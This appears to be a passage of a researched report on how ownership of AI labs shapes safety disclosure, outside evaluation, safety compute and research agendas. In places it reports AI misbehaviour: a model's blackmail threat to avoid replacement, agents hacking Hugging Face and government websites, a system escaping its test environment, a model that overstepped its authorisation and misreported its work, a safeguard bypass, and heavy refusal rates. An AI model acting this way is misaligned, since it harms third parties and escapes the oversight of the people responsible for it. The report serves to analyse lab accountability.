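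Some labs have also published embarrassing findings about their own products. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and safety test results. The card described a fictional scenario in which the model could avoid replacement by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. The model made the threat in 84% of runs in one version of the test. Anthropic could have left out this result, which made headlines around the world.

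That summer OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found two OpenAI models too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI had launched a newer model before the results appeared, and said it was substantially improved. As with DeepMind's embargo, findings do less commercial damage when they are published after the lab has a better product to sell.

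Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic for volunteering alarming information in August 2026, on the assumption that it did not silently omit the worst. Readers usually have to make that assumption. If a lab runs 100 safety tests, finds problems in 30, and publishes every good result but only half of the bad ones, readers see 15 problems in 85 tests. The failure rate appears to be 18% instead of 30%, even though every published result is true.

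Labs have also skipped or delayed system cards. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its card, and xAI launched Grok 4 without one. OpenAI issued none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. The three labs had very different owners, but all were under pressure to release models quickly. Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model. Publishing a report is therefore weaker evidence of what a lab's owners want than it used to be, though the level of detail may still be some evidence.

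Ownership can affect disclosure more directly when staff hold shares. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and had threatened to cancel their vested equity if they refused. For many of them that equity was most of their wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) describes an open letter that current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed in June. The letter warned that labs had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from voicing concerns. A nonprofit could impose the same confidentiality rules, but it could not enforce them by threatening to cancel employees' shares.

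A stock market listing can force a lab to disclose more, as it did with the risks in Anthropic's prospectus. A listed lab that hides a serious flaw also risks a lawsuit for misleading shareholders. But securities law is meant to protect investors, so it requires a lab to disclose a public danger only if that danger could also affect the share price.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Outsiders can check for selective reporting only if they can see what a lab leaves out. In September 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later. But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The labs feared that evaluators would carry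 trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Labs reasonably worry about revealing to rivals how they trained a model, but those details can also be essential for judging whether the training encouraged deception. A contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Under a clause like that, whether a safety finding is published can depend on how broadly the lab defines "confidential".

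Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators a month later. The table shows some of the main arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk staff can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
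| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, safety tests and staff, for six weeks | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

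METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, has the strongest position. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can talk to METR's six researchers much as they would to colleagues. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

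An evaluator who can read unpublished material can partly vouch for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February risk report. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on unpublished evidence, so readers could see which ones they had to take on trust.

OpenAI's terms are stricter, especially about what evaluators learn from staff. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, such as from the system's records. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours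 and mistakes, but it gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to contradict its official account.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also selects the staff Apollo can interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

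Anthropic gave METR broad access weeks before selling shares to the public, while OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, gave its evaluators less. If investor ownership drove secrecy, one would expect the opposite. Anthropic may have wanted to reassure investors and customers, or its founders may care more about outside scrutiny, but a comparison of two labs cannot show which explanation is right.

Money can compromise an evaluator's independence even if the evaluator can publish freely. Goodfire, the fourth of OpenAI's evaluators, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. A company that might sell itself to a lab has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

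Nonprofit evaluators depend on the labs too, because they need access. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack that compromised Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and received a more complete set of records only on the last visit. They told Reuters that they changed the emphasis and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, and that apart from OpenAI's redactions they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said they had worried about discouraging labs from inviting evaluators in after future incidents, and that this worry affected how they wrote and edited the report.

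That pressure comes from the labs' power to choose their evaluators, which they would have under any owner. A regulator that appointed the evaluators could remove much of that pressure. In September 2026 President Trump and leading AI executives signed a one-page accord that includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but does not specify how it should work.

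## How much compute, staff and authority safety research receives

Outside evaluators can check a lab's safety findings, but the lab decides how much safety research to do and whether to act on the results. Labs seldom publish figures on either. The most useful figures come from Anthropic, which measured how it divided its computing power (compute) during one week in July 2026.

### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

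About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company released on 17 September. Safety's share was higher, at about 12%, in research that AI systems largely carry out themselves, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

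Some news reports misread the 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported it as the share of all research computing power used by AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. But the 6% and 12% figures cover only computing for research and development, not the machines that answer customers' requests.

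If safety's share was 12% in AI-driven research and 6% overall, it must have been below 6% in the rest. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of the research computing power (an invented figure), it would account for 3 of the 6 percentage points. The other 3 would come from the remaining three quarters, where safety's share would be 4%.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because progress in safety is harder to measure. The 12% is mild evidence that Anthropic has not left safety out of its automated research. But AI agents might still achieve less per hour of compute in safety research than in capability research.

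Anthropic called its estimates conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, Soni reported for Reuters. To compare this rule with others, suppose a lab divides 100 units of research computing power as follows:

- 4 units go to tests for deception that have no other use.
- 2 units go to work that mainly helps safety but also improves the product a little.
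- 10 units go to work that helps safety and capability equally.
- 84 units go to work that helps only capability.

Anthropic's rule would presumably give this lab a safety share of 6%. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, which counts any work that improves capability as capability work and would give 4%. The lab could report 16% if it counted all work with some benefit for safety.

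The share of computing power that a lab reports for safety depends on which total it divides by and what it counts as safety work. Dean and Larsen give an illustrative disclosure in which a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 4% for other research, with most of the rest serving customers or standing idle. If the other research is all safety work, safety's share is 4% of all computing power but about 6% of research computing power. The company also uses 4% of its computing power for programs that watch for misuse by customers. If it counted those as safety work, it could report 8% of all computing power.

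Measuring safety research by the computing power it uses also understates work that relies mostly on people, as Anthropic acknowledged, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A researcher may spend weeks working out what would count as evidence that a model is hiding its aims while using hardly any computing power.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. As a rough estimate, if safety research follows the same formula, a team with 15% of a lab's researchers and 6% of its computing power would achieve about as much as a team with 10% of each, since 15^0.55 × 6^0.45 is roughly 10. The 15% is hypothetical. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's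 risks. That could be true of its staff even though safety received only 6% of research computing power.

One week is also a small sample. If a lab starts a large training run that week, safety's share of compute will fall even if the safety team's work has not changed. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, which should reduce this problem. It also expects them to change if the labs agree to slow down together.

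### A falling share can mean more safety research

A lab can give safety research more computing power while reducing its share of the total. For example, a hypothetical lab with 100 units of computing power gives 10 units (10%) to safety research and the rest to capability research. When the lab has 300 units, it gives safety research 18 units (6%), which is 1.8 times as much as before. Capability research goes from 90 units to 282, more than three times as much.

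Anthropic's spending on computing capacity tripled between 2024 and 2025, the Los Angeles Times reported. If safety research's share of that spending had halved, the amount spent on computing for safety research would still have risen by 50%.

Anthropic's draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" but, as the Hindustan Times noted, gave no figure for it. The prospectus disclosed operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing. Applying the July 2026 share to all of that computing gives about $440 million for safety. This estimate is too high to the extent that the computing served customers, and it leaves out salaries.

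Dean and Larsen want labs to disclose how they divide their computing power, either in financial disclosures or in some other document that carries legal penalties for misreporting. They propose a report as often as every two weeks, which an outside auditor would verify. They also describe ways a lab could cheat, such as labeling capability research as something else or running some of it on computers that the report does not cover.

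No comparable figure from another leading lab is publicly known. DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in 2024 that their team had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. Without DeepMind's total headcount for the same period, it is unclear whether safety's share of staff was rising. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could estimate staff numbers from public sources, and that labs that consider their division of computing power a trade secret could report it to governments in confidence.

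### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety research. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023. If its computing power then tripled every year (again an invented rate), a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given the team a small share of its total computing power.

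In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said the team never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. One of them said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

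The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power. On the loosest reading of the promise, that was enough for the first three years, but the fourth year required a larger amount. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, before that larger amount was due.

OpenAI set its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests, according to Kahn's sources. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

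Five sources said that access to computing power got worse after the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had voted for. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true, since losing Sutskever could have worsened an existing shortage.

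Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other parts of the company. There were about 25 of them, equal to roughly 3% of OpenAI's headcount six months earlier. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that they would keep increasing their safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to control future ones.

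OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for highly capable AI. It formed a small Mission Alignment team in September 2024, then disbanded it in February 2026 and reassigned its members. Other safety groups remain, including one that tests models before release. Closing a team does not prove that a lab does less safety research, because the same people may continue the work elsewhere. But cuts are easier to notice when safety research has a separate team with a promised budget.

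OpenAI's Superalignment team did not receive the computing power it was promised, even though a nonprofit board controlled the company throughout the team's existence. Kahn attributes the refusals to executives and mentions no request from Microsoft or any other investor. Investors may still have influenced the decisions indirectly, but executives short of chips would have had to choose between safety and products under any owner.

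### Weaker promises to stop

Safety researchers with plenty of money and staff may still have little authority. A lab can give them a veto over releases, make each release depend on tests they design, or merely ask for their advice, in which case managers can release a model over their objections.

Several labs promised in writing to stop if their safety measures fell behind. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The four labs are under different kinds of control (founders, a nonprofit or a listed parent company), so a shared cause such as competition explains the retreat better than any one type of owner.

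Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In a debate quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the third version for abandoning the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei answered by listing costly choices that Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying the release of its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biological information. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

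A lab that drops a promise to stop can still do so, but the decision then depends on what its leaders think at the time, and safety staff have no written rule to appeal to.

### OpenAI's held-back model

OpenAI's leaders paused training after two security incidents in 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that the company paused training for two weeks in the summer after its agents hacked Hugging Face. In September another of its systems escaped a secure testing environment and reached the internet. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to resume work on the one that had escaped.

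That month OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model still in development. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users. This is good evidence that a poor safety result can stop a release at OpenAI. It does not show who made the decision. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but the company's managers could have made this decision without it.

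The delay is weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit, because an owner who cared only about profit might have waited too. Both of Jain's reasons for the delay would also worry customers. OpenAI had just apologised to Australia after its agents broke into government websites, and another incident could have brought lawsuits or new rules. Delaying a model that works well for customers but endangers other people would be stronger evidence.

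### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training. Rivals had not agreed to match the delay, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident had prompted it. Amodei said that the company needed better security and alignment first, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

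Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers and other technical employees off teams that worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models, and was transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A total of 150 would be about 3% of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, but a much larger share of the people who build its models. Some of the transferred staff are going to security, monitoring and compliance, so safety research will gain fewer than 150 people.

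Anthropic is also testing a rule that gives safety researchers a head start. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model during that time, once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

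The delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. But Anthropic has continued smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time.

Slowing capability research may cost shareholders less than it appears to. In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that has slowed down, capability research takes only 20% of computing power and serving customers takes 51%. A lab that has been turning customers away could earn more in the short run with this split, but its shareholders would lose later if a competitor's next model came out first.

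The founders' control made the decision to delay easier, because new shareholders who objected could not have outvoted them. But that control may not have caused the delay, since most shareholders may not have objected. Before the listing, the analyst Harrison Rolfes told the Associated Press that the labs' calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors. That explanation fits the November delay less well, because Anthropic had already sold its shares, though it still benefits from a high share price.

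### Staff who doubt that their models are safe to release

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

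OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back. Six days later it announced the pretraining delay. Staff concern may have contributed to the delay, but preparations for a change of that size probably began before the article appeared. The pretraining run had been due to start in November.

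Employees have some power even without a veto. They can refuse to work on a project, speak to journalists or leave, and the labs would struggle to replace their best researchers. Those who leave, however, lose any say in later decisions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives" in a widely read post.

If a lab used a model only internally, it would earn nothing directly from it, so investors would have reason to object. The lab could still use the model to speed up its own research, which would protect its lead and might make the next model more dangerous. A lab can therefore withhold a release partly for competitive reasons. Amodei's proposals for legislation account for this by requiring risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model, before it starts using the model internally, and before it releases it.

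### Safety grades and types of owner

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is the broadest recent comparison of labs. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. Its reviewers graded nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The table shows each lab's overall result and who owns or controls it.

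| Lab | Owner or controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders on general matters; a trust elects most directors | 2.66 (C+), first |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | 2.28 (C), second |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose founders hold about half the votes | 2.01 (C), third |
| Meta | Its founder | Fourth |
| Z.ai | Founders, funds and public shareholders in Hong Kong | Fifth or sixth |
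| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba, a listed company | Fifth or sixth |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | 0.65 (F), seventh |
| DeepSeek | Its founder | 0.47 (F), eighth |
| Mistral | Founders, venture funds and strategic investors | F, ninth |

Founder-controlled labs do not score consistently higher than the others. They range from Anthropic at the top to xAI and DeepSeek near the bottom, a gap of about two points. Their founders seem to have made different choices about safety. OpenAI, which is controlled by a nonprofit, and DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly listed, differ by only 0.27 points.

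Labs are harder to compare by investors' influence, because that influence comes mainly from a lab's need for money, not from votes. Anthropic and OpenAI have depended heavily on outside money and have the highest scores, while DeepSeek, long funded by its founder's hedge fund firm, has one of the lowest. The gap could mean that investors improve safety, but it could also reflect differences between DeepSeek and the two American labs in country, customers and how much they disclose about safety.

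Disclosure affects a lab's score because the index draws on public information and on what companies tell the reviewers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Only five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition, Fortune (2025) reported. A lab that does careful work in secret could therefore score badly. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. The scores combine technical testing with governance and transparency, so a lab can gain points by publishing a policy without spending more on safety research.

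Anthropic and OpenAI also both let people or organisations with a public mission choose most of the company's directors. If grades were unrelated to ownership and governance, two labs picked in advance would take the top two places only once in 36 tries. But nobody picked these two in advance, and with nine labs it is easy to find some feature that the leaders share. Both labs' founders also chose unusual structures because they were worried about dangerous AI, and that worry could have led them to do more safety research under any structure.

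Changes in the rankings over time might help distinguish the founders' influence from that of the structures they built, but so far they show little. Between the December 2025 edition and the summer one, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. SpaceX bought xAI and then went public during those months, so either event might have contributed to xAI's fall. However, Musk held the deciding votes at xAI before and after, and Mark Zuckerberg held them at Meta throughout its rise.

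## Which safety questions investor-owned labs study

Safety budgets and grades do not show which dangers a lab's researchers study. One would expect owners who mainly want a return to favour safety research that attracts customers or prevents lawsuits, and to neglect research that mostly protects other people. The labs' published papers partly fit that expectation, though universities also neglect much of the same research.

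### Who gains from safety research

Some safety research improves the product. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, reports in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it retrained a language model to produce half as many hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Customers notice such a gain and will pay for it. Many also want filters against misuse, since a shop does not want the chatbot on its website to explain how to make explosives.

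Testing a model before release protects the company as well as the public, because a lab that finds a serious fault early may avoid a lawsuit. Before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI had outside groups test the model for deception, hacking ability and skill at planning laboratory work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

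Research into harms from the use of AI, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot or misinformation that reaches people who have never used one, mostly benefits the public. The public also gains most from findings that argue against releasing a model. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, needed six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every kind of request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model. Another round of tests would have been worth more to the public than to OpenAI, because a bad result could have delayed the release.

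Courts can change who benefits from safety research. Families have sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over claims that its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. If a company has to pay for such harm, research that prevents it protects the company as well as its users, so the company captures more of the benefit.

### What five companies and six universities published

Strauss and colleagues compared papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "language model" or "GPT". OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They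 left out system cards and ended up with 9,439 papers on generative AI.

To find the safety papers, the researchers kept those containing words such as "risk", "bias" or "alignment", then used an OpenAI model to check from the title and abstract whether each was about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, which the model sorted into eight categories. Each institution received credit for a paper and its citations in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half the credit.

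Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities, so their choice of questions probably influences what other researchers study. Company papers were also cited more across all generative AI research, with an average of 78 citations compared with 22 for university papers. Company averages ranged from 32 at Microsoft to 278 at OpenAI, and university averages ranged from 17 to 30. The true gap is probably wider, because the data omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Part of the gap may come from researchers citing the paper that introduced whichever model they used.

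Safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety papers were concentrated in alignment and testing, and most of that testing took place before release. University researchers did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues estimate that only 15% to 35% of testing papers dealt substantively with models in real use, and that this share differed little between companies and universities.

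They also searched every paper for words connected with eight areas where deployed AI could do serious harm. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table shows rates for six of the areas, calculated from their counts.

| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
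| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Persuasion, flattery and other behaviour | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Relative to their output, companies published twice as much as universities on accuracy, which customers care about, and less than half as much on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. Excluding accuracy widens the overall gap to roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities. This is the study's best evidence that commercial motives affect which questions companies choose.

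The counts are small, however; the companies' figure for misinformation, for example, represents eight papers in five years. The search also returned papers that have little to do with harm, since only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. Universities may lead in medicine because many of them run hospitals. The rates are approximate because the paper gives two totals for the companies' output, 1,527 and 1,272 papers.

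The companies and universities barely differed in their research on persuasion and flattery. Neither published anything in the sample on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, although the labs plainly work on filters. Publication records therefore omit some research that helps the labs' business, as well as any that would embarrass the labs.

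### Why universities are a poor test of ownership

Universities have no shareholders, but they also differ from AI companies in their data, equipment, staff and reasons to publish. The sample also has no large AI lab without outside money, since even OpenAI's nonprofit board relied on investors. To isolate the effect of ownership, a study would have to track which questions the same labs study before and after a change of owner, or find similar labs that never took investors' money.

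Researchers' own beliefs are one alternative explanation, since a researcher who fears that AI will escape human control would probably study alignment at a charity too. Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives, but also a long-standing concern with human extinction, which leads researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 3,555 papers and found a similar split. AI safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate dangers from more capable models, while AI ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and harm that AI already causes. Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind.

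Studying people is also slow and expensive. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71% of them academics, and interviewed 17. Respondents rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle to research on human subjects, followed by lack of funding. One researcher lost a grant and could not run a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. These obstacles help explain why even university researchers publish so little about harm to users.

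### Whether labs study what only they can

Defenders of the labs can argue that this division of work is sensible. Only a lab can test its model before release or examine how training changed it, unless it gives outsiders access, and few universities could afford the computing power. But a university can interview people who use chatbots. If labs and universities each do the work the other cannot, labs would publish mostly on alignment and pre-release testing, whoever owns them.

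But labs also hold the best evidence about harms that occur when people use their models, including records of conversations and reports of failures. If labs concentrated on questions that only they could answer, we would expect them to publish a great deal about those harms. Anthropic did build Clio, a tool that finds patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy. Strauss and colleagues point out that it covered people using Anthropic's own app but not business customers who build products on its models.

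Labs have reasons to hold such records back. Customers expect privacy, and conversations that show harm could help people sue the labs. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples and accredited auditors fuller access, with some legal protection for companies that share. If labs with this protection published more about harms that occur when people use their products, that would suggest they had held back out of fear of lawsuits rather than lack of interest.

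Outsiders can also study training when a developer lets them. Goodfire's researchers worked with models from the nonprofit institute Ai2, which publishes its training data and methods as well as its weights. They predicted how a full training run would change a model's behaviour before the run took place, and traced a decline in safety to individual training examples. The labs' defence is therefore strongest for dangers that appear only in the most capable models, which are not open.

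Labs keep even those models closed partly by choice, as OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators show. But OpenAI still influences which questions the evaluators study. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, the first four assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and none covers harm to the public from released products.

### What company money does to medical research

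Evidence about sponsorship is stronger in medicine because there are thousands of trials on similar questions, and most disclose their funding. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

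Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

Poor technique does not seem to explain the gap, since sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment). One explanation is that companies choose easier comparisons. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be accurate without showing whether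 a rival's drug works better.

Sponsors can also control the data. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 company-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor in only one trial. But companies may pay for large trials mainly when early results look promising, and in that case a high success rate need not mean bias. Cochrane rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality.

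Sponsors can bias a body of research even if every result is right, by paying for some questions and ignoring others. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 articles on this problem in medicine, food, tobacco and other fields. Of these, 19 showed that companies tend to favour questions about things they can sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018), where the researchers worked. In a separate study of projects sponsored by food companies, Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, while 10% looked at highly processed food. That mix would draw attention away from the sponsors' products even if every project was accurate.

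Economists and sociologists still disagree about how much company money changes what universities study. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies on both sides and notes that many of them rely on interviews with researchers who may not notice the influence. Companies can also influence scientists they never fund, if those scientists take up topics that company research has made prominent.

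Bias in the choice of questions and bias in the results need different remedies. An outside evaluator can catch a lab that exaggerates how well its model resists misuse, but if no lab studies chatbot dependence, somebody else has to pay for that research. The figures from Strauss and colleagues concern the choice of questions. No study comparable to Cochrane's has shown whether AI labs' own safety tests give more favourable results than independent ones. A nonprofit manager interviewed by Bo and colleagues worried that labs have business reasons to make their models look robust, but this is one person's opinion.

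The medical evidence also concerns companies that test what they sell. An AI lab that tests its own model is in the same position, even if its owner is a nonprofit that depends on the lab's sales. A financial investor who demands growth could strengthen the lab's motive to report favorable results, but the medical studies do not measure that effect.

### Goodfire and the sale of safety research

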